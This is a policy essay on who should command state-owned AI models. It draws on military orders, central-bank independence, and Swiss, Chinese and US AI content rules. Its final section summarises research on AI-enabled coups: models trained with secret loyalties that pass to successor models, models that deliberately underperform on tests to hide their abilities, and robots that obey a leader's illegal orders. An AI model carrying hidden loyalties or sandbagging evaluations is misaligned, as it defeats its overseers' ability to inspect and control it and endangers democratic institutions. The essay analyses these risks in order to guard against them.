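On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of the US Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, posted a video telling serving troops and intelligence officers, "You can refuse illegal orders." The members did not name any order they considered illegal, although the armed forces were then bombing boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. President Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death".

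The lawmakers were right that troops must refuse patently illegal orders. But the video left out the presumption that orders are lawful and the risk a soldier takes by refusing one. Critics could fairly say these omissions might encourage a soldier to disobey an order she merely disliked. The lawmakers could reply that they had only restated a duty that military training already covers.

Senator Mark Kelly, one of the six, is a retired navy captain and remains subject to military law. The Pentagon opened an investigation into him within a week. On 5 January 2026 Hegseth censured him and began proceedings that could lower his retirement rank and pension. Kelly sued. On 10 February a federal grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers. Two days later Judge Richard Leon blocked Kelly's punishment, holding that he was likely to win his free-speech claim and that the tighter limits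 on what serving troops may say do not extend to retired ones. The government appealed.

Neither the judge nor the grand jury decided whether the boat strikes were lawful, so these proceedings gave no guidance to a sailor who doubted an order to fire on a boat and had to decide whether to obey. A model instructed only to "refuse illegal orders" would have the same problem. Its specification needs to include examples of orders to refuse and state where to send doubtful ones.

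### Hesitation in combat

A commander could reasonably worry that a model that second-guesses orders will be useless in combat. If a missile is ten seconds away, a model that takes eight seconds for legal analysis has probably failed to protect its crew. An enemy who learned what makes the model hesitate could also exploit that hesitation, for example by broadcasting false reports of civilians near every gun.

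Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports that Hegseth promised in March that "no stupid rules of engagement" would affect the operation against Iran, and that he had written earlier that such rules tied the hands of American troops.

The best evidence for this complaint comes from cases where a refusal may have led to deaths. *Rules of Engagement* (Amore, 2013) describes a battle at Ganjgal in Afghanistan, where an American lieutenant surrounded by enemy fire radioed the enemy's coordinates and asked for artillery. Officers at the operations centre refused. Amore considers the request lawful and believes that the rules of engagement and a misapplication of the law of armed conflict contributed to American deaths there.

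If the request was lawful, better rules might have helped the lieutenant. The officers in the operations centre were not under fire and had to apply general restrictions to a place they could not see. A commander could have reduced the arguing over the radio by deciding, before the patrol left, which targets around the village the artillery was allowed to hit and what an observer had to report before it fired.

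The same case for clear limits appears in the American standing rules, which call for properly written rules and properly trained commanders "to avoid any hesitation" over whether and how to use force. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) describes rules of engagement as a control system that connects battlefield decisions with strategy, law and the risk of escalation. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) adds that they must always comply with the laws of war. Admiral Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, wrote to his commanders that not targeting civilians sets the United States apart from its adversaries.

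This argument is persuasive when applied to a model if the limit is specific. A model can compare a target's position with a list of hospitals in a fraction of a second. Judging whether an attack is proportionate can take a person much longer, and a model that does it quickly may do it badly. Commanders and lawyers should therefore make as many of these judgements as they can before the operation. During it, the model would check the resulting permissions and refuse the few orders that are manifestly unlawful.

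Even clear limits can be wrong, and if a list of protected sites omits a hospital, a fast model will apply the mistake to every attack in the area. Speed also makes human checks less useful. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that warning from a September hearing in Washington. An officer who approves a target every few seconds is probably not examining the model's work closely. The rules could limit the model to proposing only as many targets as staff can check, although this would give up some of the speed that made the model attractive.

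It also matters who writes the limits. In Trump's first term, a single dissent during the approval process could halt some counterterrorism operations, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. After the administration removed senior military lawyers in February 2025, Hegseth said there should be no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief". If lawyers fear dismissal for objecting, they may approve permissions they would once have questioned, and the model would then apply bad rules automatically.

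A model also has to act when it loses contact with the people who could answer its questions. The American rules for troops serving under a multinational command offer a partial guide. If that command's rules seem to conflict with the troops' right of self-defence, the troops refer the matter up the American military chain of command and follow American rules until they have an answer. A model that lost contact could similarly keep using its last verified permissions until a set expiry time, and continue to help its crew defend themselves after that. It should not treat a lack of response from headquarters as permission for anything new.

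## Who may give orders to state-owned companies and central banks

A state-owned AI lab would probably be a company or a public body with its own board and managers, rather than part of the civil service or the army. Governments already own many such organisations, and some have passed laws that limit how ministers may give them orders.

Suppose a state-owned lab is about to release a new model. The finance ministry holds the shares and wants the release soon, because it has budgeted for a dividend. The safety regulator has found a fault and wants a delay. The defence ministry, the lab's largest customer, wants a version that refuses fewer requests, and the prime minister's office would like the model announced before an election. All four speak for the government. A private lab's chief executive could tell a regulator's order from a customer's wish, but at the state-owned lab any of the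 four might influence whether the chief executive keeps her job.

### Separating the owner from the regulator

The main international standard for state-owned companies is the *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. It describes two opposite failures. Ministers may meddle for political reasons, which leaves nobody clearly responsible for the results, or the state may pay so little attention that managers run the company for their own benefit. These managers may also have little fear of a takeover or bankruptcy, which help to discipline managers in private companies.

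The OECD asks each government to give its shareholder powers to one ownership body, or at least to have one body coordinate their use, and to keep that body separate from the officials who regulate the market. The ownership body should set broad goals, an independent board should supervise the managers, and ministers should stay out of daily business. If the government wants the company to do something unprofitable for the public's benefit, such as serving remote villages, it should disclose that duty.

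In the example, only the ownership body could then speak to the lab as its owner, through the board. The regulator could delay the release under the same law that applies to private labs. The defence ministry would have to negotiate a contract, and the prime minister's office would have no channel of its own to the lab.

It is less clear who should control the specification. How politely the model declines a request is a matter of day-to-day management, but a decision to rank ministers above courts changes the lab's purpose. The state, as owner, could fairly claim a say in that ranking, but its interference would also be most dangerous there.

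The Guidelines are not binding. After almost two decades, the OECD reports that state owners have become more professional and boards more independent, but finds that implementation "still varies considerably between jurisdictions". It also notes friction when regulators act against companies their own government controls. The R Street Institute quotes other OECD work that describes state companies as vulnerable to misuse for political finance, patronage and personal enrichment.

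A government can also have a lot of influence over a company that isn't state-owned under the OECD's definition. The OECD counts a company as state-owned if the state has most of the votes or equivalent control, such as the power to appoint most of the board. A small stake of the kind discussed in 2026 would not be enough by itself. A "golden share", which carries special rights such as a veto, counts only if those rights are extensive. A government with a veto over one clause of a lab's specification could therefore control the part of the model it cared about most and still plausibly deny that it controlled the company.

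### Does public ownership politicise AI?

R Street, which favours free markets, argues that once the government has a stake in an AI company, decisions about a model's design and acceptable outputs become political, and that companies would then compete for officials' favour. Its best example is US Steel, where the Trump administration used its golden share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. R Street fears that officials with similar rights in an AI company would use them to influence what its models tell people.

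The steel case is good evidence that a government will use a special share for political ends, at least when jobs are at stake. R Street also describes how private airlines captured the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American fares and routes, and how the head of the Federal Communications Commission threatened private broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. Governments can evidently politicise an industry without owning any of it, so keeping the labs private would not remove the danger.

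Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that private ownership has already corrupted both companies' original missions. They want the government to turn the companies into public agencies if the companies fail in the financial markets. Research would continue in something like the existing national laboratories, under closer oversight from Congress, and publicly owned utilities would run the data centres. The models could be open to inspection and free of advertising, and would respond to the public's demands instead of shareholders'.

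This is a fair reply to R Street, which says much less about the interests of private owners. But Schneier and Sanders do not explain who could give orders to the new agencies. "Democratic oversight" could mean that a congressional committee reads the lab's reports, or that the president tells the lab's director what to change.

Their plan also applies to companies that cannot cover their own costs, so the new labs would probably need public money every year. Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl (2025), in *Don't Take It for Granted*, describe a similar risk at the Bank of Canada. The Bank normally funds itself with interest from its bonds, but losses on its pandemic bond purchases left it about C$9 billion in the red. They worry that a bank dependent on government funding would face pressure to pursue other goals. A lab with enormous computing bills would be even more exposed, because a ministry could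 threaten its budget without giving it an order.

### Three powers to overrule a central bank

Central banks are strong evidence that a state can own a powerful institution and still limit its own control over it. Canada's finance minister holds all 100,000 shares in the Bank of Canada but cannot use them to set interest rates. The bank was privately owned until 1938, when the state took it over because of concerns that outside interests would influence it.

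The Canadian government and the Bank of Canada agree on a goal, currently 2% inflation, and the bank chooses how to reach it. They divide the work this way mainly because governments are tempted to lower interest rates before elections, which helps employment at first but raises prices later. Kronick and colleagues cite data from 18 countries showing that countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation between 1970 and 1999. The correlation is weak after 1999, which they attribute to most countries having made their central banks independent by then.

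A legislature that set a lab's root rules in a similar way would find the lab's success harder to judge, because no monthly figure measures how well a model respects the courts.

Voters still hold governments responsible for the economy, so Australia, Canada and Britain each let ministers overrule the bank by a formal order.

| | Australia, section 11 | Canada, section 14 | Britain, section 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
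| Condition | The government and a board of the bank disagree on whether a policy best serves Australians | The minister and the bank disagree on monetary policy | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it |
| Who decides | The Governor-General, on ministers' advice | The finance minister, with cabinet approval | The Treasury, after consulting the bank's governor |
| Form | An order that sets the policy | A written directive in specific terms | An order made as a statutory instrument |
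| What becomes public | The order and both sides' statements | The directive | The order |
| Parliament's part | Receives the papers within 15 sitting days, without a required vote | Receives the directive within 15 days if sitting, without a required vote | Both Houses must approve within 28 days |
| When it lapses | No fixed limit | On the date in the directive | After 28 days without approval, and after three months in any case |
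| Use so far | Never | Never | No known use |

**Australia.** Under the *Reserve Bank Act 1959*, members of the board that sets interest rates are "not subject to direction from anyone", except as section 11 provides. If the Treasurer (the finance minister) and the board cannot agree, the board must write a statement on the dispute. If the government then overrules the board, the Treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility, and must put both the board's and the government's statements before Parliament. This gives the board an official way to make its objection public.

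An independent review recommended abolishing this power, and the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, at first agreed. Grudnoff (2024), in *Senate Economics Legislation Committee submission on Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms)*, called abolition an error because control of monetary policy is so important. InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) reported that Chalmers backed down in August 2024 and offered to limit the power to emergencies, and that the government then kept it in a deal with the Greens. But the Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* contains no emergency test. It repealed only the first subsection of section 11 and required two of the bank's boards to keep the government informed.

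Campaigners now want the government to use the power. In November 2026 the board voted six to three to raise interest rates to 4.85%, the fifth rise that year. *Recession fears spark calls for Albanese to overturn RBA rate rise*, in The Point, reports that unemployment had reached 4.9% in October, about a year earlier than the bank had forecast. The Point belongs to the Australia Institute, the think tank behind the campaign. The institute's petition, *Overrule the RBA's latest rate rise and steer Australia away from recession!*, calls on Parliament to reverse the latest rise, although section 11 gives that decision to ministers.

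The Canadian government's power to direct its central bank grew out of a dispute with the bank's governor, James Coyne. In the late 1950s, Coyne kept credit tight while John Diefenbaker's government wanted expansion, and he gave speeches blaming the country's troubles on the government's budgets. Ministers had no legal power to direct or dismiss him, and they had been telling voters that monetary policy was the bank's responsibility.

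*The Value of a "Coyne"* (Macfarlane 2008) describes how the dispute became personal. In March 1961 the finance minister learned that the bank's directors had almost doubled Coyne's pension to $25,000 a year. Coyne refused to resign, so in June the government introduced a one-clause bill declaring his office vacant. The House of Commons passed it. A Senate committee heard evidence only from Coyne, cleared him and recommended dropping the bill. He resigned the same day. Macfarlane thinks the government was right to want him out, but few Canadians agreed at the time. In the 1962 election Diefenbaker's party fell from 208 seats to 116, though it is hard to know how much of that was due to Coyne.

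Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, would take the job only if the government clarified who was ultimately responsible. It did so in 1967, in what is now section 14 of the Government of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), which lets ministers overrule the bank. If ministers had held that power in 1961, they could have ordered a change of policy and defended it on its merits, without attacking Coyne's pension. A state-owned lab would have the same problem if the law gave ministers no procedure for overruling it, because a minister who wanted a different rule would have to remove the person who refused to write it.

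Britain's power to give such orders is the narrowest. Until 1998 the Treasury could direct the Bank of England on monetary policy under a general power in a 1946 Act. The Bank of England explains that the 1998 Act removed monetary policy from that power. The Treasury can now give such orders only under section 19, in the UK Parliament's *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998). While an order is in force, the bank's legal objectives for monetary policy, the first of which is price stability, have no effect, so the bank does not have to choose between its objectives and a lawful order that conflicts with them.

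### Why ministers leave these powers alone

A minister who uses one of these powers has to sign and publish a document, and takes the blame if inflation rises. Investors may sell the country's bonds the same day. In Canada the governor would also be expected to resign at once, according to Kronick and colleagues, although section 14 does not require it. The minister can always overrule the bank, but these consequences give her a strong reason to reach an agreement with it first.

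Kronick and colleagues worry that this deterrent may be too weak. They consider abolishing the Canadian minister's power to issue directives, or allowing its use only after the bank has missed its inflation target for some time. They prefer requiring the minister to bring a motion to Parliament before issuing a directive, so that the opposition and the markets can react first.

Ministers in three countries are not known to have ever used the power, which suggests that the consequences of using it deter them. But the record would look the same if they had got what they wanted by other means. The Fraser Institute's *The Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence* finds that informal understandings and personal dealings have been vital to the relationship between the bank and the government, so the wording of a law can show only part of that relationship.

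### An order to lift a rule

A hypothetical country has combined the three laws into a procedure for its state-owned lab. Parliament has fixed the root rules in statute, so no minister can lift them. The lab's board controls the rest of the specification, including a rule that the model writes working attack code only for the national cyber agency. Criminals then lock the computers of several hospitals, and the interior minister wants the model to write attack code for the police too, so they can break into the criminals' servers.

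She asks the board on 14 July. The board suggests that the cyber agency do the work for the police, but she thinks that would be too slow. Three days later the board warns her in a statement that the police have nowhere safe to test such code and that a mistake could damage the hospitals' networks. The cabinet sides with her. On 20 July she signs and publishes an order that adds an exception for one police unit and expires on 19 October. In the order she accepts responsibility for the results, and she publishes the board's statement with it.

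As under OpenAI's Model Spec, the order has to change the old rule itself, because a new permission alone would conflict with it.

The lab now has to comply. If its staff have trained the model to accept such exceptions, they can add one to a system message used only in the police unit's conversations, and delete it in October. Otherwise they must train a second version of the model, which will still write attack code after the order expires. The order should therefore name someone to withdraw that version and confirm that no copies remain in use. A central bank can reverse its decision more easily by setting the old interest rate again, although it cannot undo what people borrowed in the meantime.

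### Speed, secrecy and informal pressure

Parliament may act too late. Under the British rule, the minister's order would lapse after 28 days without approval, but the count pauses whenever either House is away for more than four days. If a six-week recess began on 21 July, the order could last until 27 September, its 70th day. If the police made 200 requests a day (an invented figure), they would have 14,000 pieces of attack code by then, and Parliament could not take them back by rejecting the order.

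Requiring a vote beforehand, as Kronick and colleagues propose for Canada, would prevent this but could leave the hospitals waiting for days. The law could instead allow a small number of uses immediately, perhaps 50, each approved by a named officer, and require a vote for more. Limiting the number of uses would be better than limiting the number of days, because a model can do so much in one day.

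Publishing an order can also reveal secrets. A central bank wants people to know its interest rate, so the government can safely publish an order about it. But publishing the hospital order would warn the criminals that the police were about to attack their servers, and many defence orders would be even more sensitive. For these, the government could publish only the order's existence and expiry date, and send the full text to the auditor and a parliamentary committee, much as British accounting officers do with confidential directions.

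That would keep a record of who was responsible, but it would spare the minister most of the political damage, since voters cannot object to an order they have not read. Even a published order might do a minister little harm, because no group watches a model's specification as closely as investors watch interest rates, and few voters would notice a change to one clause. If a state copied the central-bank procedure for its model, ministers might therefore use it much more often than they do with central banks.

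Ministers can also avoid the procedure. In 2023 three Canadian provincial premiers wrote to the Bank of Canada asking it not to raise interest rates again. Perspectives Journal's *Bank of Canada Independence Vs. Accountability* recounts that the governor, Tiff Macklem, told them they were putting the bank's independence at risk. The finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, then publicly welcomed a decision to hold rates steady. None of them issued a directive, and the premiers had no power to do so. Daly's *Central Bank Independence* raises the possibility that where the law provides a formal way to give directions, no other way is lawful, but treats the question as unsettled.

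These attempts at persuasion were at least public. The interest rate is also public, so economists can ask why it moved. If a minister telephones the director of a state-owned lab and the next model refuses slightly fewer requests, outsiders might not notice the change. A law could make a formal order the only way for a minister to alter the specification, and require the director to record every conversation with ministers about it. If a minister hinted at a change, the director could then ask for a written order.

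A minister could still wait for the director's term to end and appoint someone more agreeable. Diefenbaker's cabinet had planned to replace Coyne this way before it learned of his pension. In the United States, a president might not have to wait, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* a law protecting the lab's leaders from dismissal would probably survive only if the courts treated the lab like the Federal Reserve.

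## Rules that states already write for AI models

Public bodies in Switzerland, China and the United States have already written rules for how AI models should behave, but none wrote them for a state-owned frontier model. Swiss public universities built their own model, but it is well behind the best ones. China's rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public, and the American rules apply mainly to models that federal agencies buy. All three sets of rules cover what a model says in far more detail than whose instructions it follows.

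### A Swiss charter for contested questions

Apertus is a language model from two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. According to Ibrahim (2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the*), it had passed four million downloads by September 2026 but was still weak on key tasks. The canton of Ticino is introducing an Apertus-based translation system for its staff (EPFL, *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*).

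The developers trained Apertus differently on contested questions, as Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues explain in *Apertus* (2025). For ordinary requests, they used an existing reward model, which scores answers for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. They thought such a model would not reflect a particular population's values on moral and political matters, so they wrote the Swiss AI Charter.

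The eleven articles of the Swiss AI Charter are based on Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. Under Article 7, for example, the model should present information neutrally and encourage careful steps instead of abrupt change. Many Swiss voters would probably find that reasonable, but a preference for gradual change is a political position. Someone campaigning to abolish a law quickly could fairly object that the model is biased against her campaign.

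To test public agreement, the developers recruited 163 Swiss residents and showed them one article at a time. About 88% passed an attention check, leaving roughly 143 people. On average, 97.3% of those with an opinion said chatbots should usually or always follow the article. Agreement falls to about 91% when people who answered "neutral" or "unsure" are included.

That is still high, but few people would reject principles such as accuracy and courtesy. The survey is weaker evidence of what people want when principles conflict. In a second task, respondents ranked the articles by importance and put those on value conflicts and collective decisions fairly low. Neither task covered whose instructions a model should follow.

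Suppose the contested question is whether Switzerland should join the European Union. Several models, including an early version of Apertus, write answers, some in the voice of invented people. Another model, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole charter and rates each answer from 1 to 9 without explaining the rating. The developers then compare each rating with the ratings of ten answers from the early Apertus. An answer that scores at least as well as eight of the ten gets a reward of 0.8, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

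Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, judged how well each answer matched Swiss constitutional values. This doesn't mean the scores were skewed. The developers checked the judge on answers they had deliberately made worse, but a bad answer is easier to spot than a slightly biased one. A state that writes its own charter may still leave much of the interpretation to whoever trained the judge model.

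The developers also recommend a system message that summarises the charter. LM Studio's *Apertus v1.5* shows that the newer version keeps many of the same points. The developers publish the model's weights, training data and code, so anyone can check how the charter was used in training or retrain the model without it.

### China's values and pass rates

Seven central bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4, in the law firm Sidley's translation (2023), requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also bars them from inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The academics Zou and Zhang say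 the Measures focus particularly on the safety and security of content.

The Measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A model that only an army or a ministry used would therefore probably fall outside them.

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), turns these values into tests. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight of them count as violations of core socialist values, ranging from separatism to pornography and harmful false information. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical information. The provider of a service builds three banks of test questions:

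| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample for a manual check | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and a model fails if it refuses more than 15 of the 300 sampled questions. A provider therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics. The first test also covers the model's answers on these subjects, so together the tests push it towards answers that officials would accept.

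The provider usually checks the model first. The standard's 2024 predecessor, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, was for providers carrying out their own safety assessments. Regulators and outside testers can use the current standard as a reference. Among other measures, it suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If the provider uses the same questions both times, a pass may show only that the model has learned those questions.

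Companies such as Baidu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the police ministry. The American research centre that translated it is unsure whether the stricter requirements can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

China's government controls AI services mainly through its filing system. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file with the internet regulator. Those that only call an already filed model must register with the regulator's local office instead. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). An application must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number.

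Providers also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it at least once a week. A new ban on a topic could therefore reach a product within days, with no change to the published standard. The standard does not require providers to publish their keywords or test questions.

China still has no national law specifically on AI, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November, a day after an official of the state planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive one. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the cabinet put such legislation on its agenda in May. The national legislature included it in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that no official draft has appeared. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an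 article on AI but no detailed duties for companies, so the detailed rules remain in measures and standards that officials can change without a legislative vote.

A draft revision of China's rules for internet services deals more directly with authority. According to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), it has a new section on AI services and requires providers and their supervisors to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party. It also divides supervision between the internet regulator, the telecoms authority and the police. A specification could turn the requirement to uphold Party leadership into a root rule that puts the Party first, but the model would still need a way to determine which official spoke for the Party when two disagreed.

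### The American rule on neutrality

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and expresses uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model is a nonpartisan tool, and that its developer may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

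Career officials may write one-sided defences of their department's policy, and the exception for users' requests lets a press officer ask a model for one. But the truth-seeking principle covers only requests for facts or analysis. It isn't clear that it would apply if a minister asked a model to add a misleading statistic to a speech, because she would not be asking what was true.

The budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), followed on 11 December 2025. It requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models. For example, an agency that wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about benefits must ask the supplier for a usage policy, guidance for users, a way to report biased answers, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results.

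Because the public will use this chatbot, the agency may decide that it also needs the system message, the content filters and the results of bias tests. One such test compares the model's answers to matching requests about opposing political positions. The order allows suppliers to disclose ideological judgements by handing over the model's specification, and under the guidance, agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. If a supplier breaches the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. The GSA's first draft clause would have banned refusals in general, but neither the order nor the guidance does.

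The order's defence is that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but does not have to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Its best example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in the images it generated. Buyers of any political view could object to that error.

The neutrality principle is harder to defend, because the only ideology the order names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion". The order counts unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of that ideology, although researchers study both as questions of fact. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts this with President Biden's order, which treated discrimination by AI systems as a danger to prevent. Vought's guidance restates the neutrality principle without naming any ideology, but the order's wording remains in force.

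Senator Markey argued that Republicans were using state power to make companies adopt certain political views, in violation of the First Amendment (*Trump’s order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says*). The option to disclose weakens this objection, since a company can keep an ideological judgement in its model if users can easily see it. But a company that depends on federal contracts might remove the judgement anyway to avoid a dispute with the government.

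CDO Magazine reports that researchers and industry experts have also questioned whether a model can be truly neutral. Paired requests can show whether a model writes a more favorable essay about one party than the other, but not how much space an answer on climate change should give to people who deny it. The two principles may conflict on such a question.

The rules would count a state-owned lab as an agency if it were a corporation wholly owned by the government. If such a lab developed a model itself, it would only have to consider whether to apply the guidance's requirements, although the guidance expects it to document how it trained and tested the model. The requirements also exempt national security systems. The lab might therefore face a looser neutrality rule than a private company selling to the same government, unless other agencies that used its model had to demand the usual contract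 terms.

### Content rules in a conflict of authority

| | Switzerland | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | Researchers at public institutions | Central bodies wrote the Measures; officials, companies and researchers drafted the standard | The president, then his budget director |
| Who can change it | The Swiss AI Initiative, which plans to invite wider participation | The bodies that issued the Measures and the standard | The president, or the budget director for the guidance |
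| What is public | The charter, training data and code | The Measures and the standard | The order and the guidance |
| What it mostly governs | Answers on contested questions | What public services generate and refuse | Accuracy and political slant |
| Nearest rule on authority | Defer to the "most appropriate level of expertise or authority" | A draft rule on upholding Party leadership | Agencies may ask what a supplier changed to satisfy other governments |

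The American text is the easiest to change because one person can revise the order with a signature. The guidance will also expire in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

The guidance's clause on other governments is the only one in the American texts that deals directly with competing public authorities. Under it, a federal agency can ask whether a supplier altered its model to comply with, say, European or Californian law. The agency would learn of a possible conflict, but the guidance does not specify whose law the model should follow.

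There is a good reason for this gap. When an agency uses a private company's model, the agency's managers decide who may instruct it, and a court can address its orders to those managers. There was therefore little need for these texts to build that arrangement into the model. A government would need to build it in if it let a model act on its own across several departments.

The Swiss charter might still settle the earlier dispute between the minister, the general and the judge over phone-location records. The minister wanted the names of people near a bombing, the general wanted to keep the names at headquarters, and the judge ordered the search to stop. The charter presumes against irreversible actions. Nobody can take back names once the ministry has them, but the army can resume a search after a hearing. So the model would probably stop the search and send nothing, as the judge had ordered.

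However, it would do so because of what she asked for, not because of her office. If she had ordered the army to delete the records and the general had wanted to keep them, the same presumption would favour the general. The charter's clause on the appropriate level of authority comes from subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the most local level that can handle them. That might help a model choose between a canton and the federal government, but it does not rank a minister against a court.

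If the Chinese standard applied to the search, both harm to national security and violations of privacy would count as risks, but the standard does not rank them. The American rules would probably exempt the army's system. In a civilian agency, the truth-seeking rule would require the model to answer accurately if an official asked whether a court had ordered a halt, but it would not require the model to halt.

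A state could still borrow China's method of testing refusals in both directions, using orders instead of questions. It could write 500 orders that the model should refuse and 500 that it should carry out. In the earlier invented example of a ministry's orders, the more cautious model refused 9 of 10 unlawful orders (90%) and 30 of 990 lawful ones (3%). Under China's pass rates, it would fail the first test and pass the second. Before writing such a test, the state would have to decide whether the model should refuse or carry out a minister's order that a court had forbidden.

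## Who could rewrite the specification in a government AI project

A state can rank courts above ministers in its model's order of authority, but whoever can change the text or retrain the model has more power over it than either. Every order of authority has this weakness, however well it is worded. In South Korea in 2024, several officers slowed an attempt to use the army against parliament, and nobody could have quickly retrained them to comply, as someone could with a model.

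### How AI could help a small group take power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the worst use of this power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at work such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and identifies three ways such AI would make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

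The most visible danger is AI that is openly loyal to one leader, because it could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. In one scenario, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. When the head of state later gives illegal orders, the robots obey. A specification written in a hurry could leave this gap even if nobody writing it planned a coup.

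A secret loyalty is harder to notice. It is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve a person or group its specification does not name. The paper presents the heads of AI labs as the greatest concern. If AI agents do most of a lab's research, its director could tell the agents to build the loyalty into the next model without any employee knowing. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors until one of them ran military systems, all without any change to the published specification.

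A few officials might also keep the strongest model to themselves on security grounds. They could use it to plan a takeover and have it do badly on tests to hide its abilities from everyone else. This would be easier if the state project had absorbed its competitors, since no other lab would have the skill to check its models.

AI labs have already handed much of their research to agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. The share of the company's AI research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. This suggests that few people would be in a position to notice a plot, though it isn't evidence that one exists.

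### Rules for specifications and contracts

Forethought wants specifications to require models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a lab's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. Secret loyalties need their own rule because inserting one may not be illegal. Government models should also not serve a political party or an official's private interests.

For the armed forces, the main rule is that no single person should control enough AI systems to stage a coup. Each officer might command only a small group of autonomous weapons, or several people might have to approve any order to a large group. The authors suggest, more tentatively, that such weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens.

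They also want models to alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages a model from making such reports on its own initiative. A state could leave the model less discretion by specifying which kinds of request to report and to whom.

A contract between a company and a government could limit what the government does with the company's model and give each side a veto over especially dangerous projects. The government could not rewrite those terms alone. Under full state ownership, the government would control both sides of the contract. Forethought therefore prefers partnerships with private companies to nationalisation, and suggests that several organisations sell access to whatever a central project trains. It also wants armies to use several suppliers whose own AI comes from different labs. If three weapons manufacturers all relied on one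 lab's model and that model had a hidden loyalty, all three could build the loyalty into their products.

### Could a leader simply remove the rules?

Anyone powerful enough to stage a coup may be powerful enough to delete the safeguards first. One reply is that many potential usurpers are probably opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Removing a safeguard takes effort and alarms other powerful people, who have their own reasons to keep it. This reply is convincing while a leader still depends on those people. It is much weaker once AI has replaced them, so the safeguards would have to be in place before then.

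The rules could also hinder honest work. A researcher who studies secret loyalties has to build models that have them, and fixing a software flaw, like exploiting it, starts with finding it. Forethought suggests that models could help with such work while the lab logs it and compares the logs with each person's duties. For riskier work, several people could approve it in advance.

A single national project might also have advantages. It could end a race between companies, spend more on safety and guard its weights better against foreign spies. The paper gives weight to these benefits but recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

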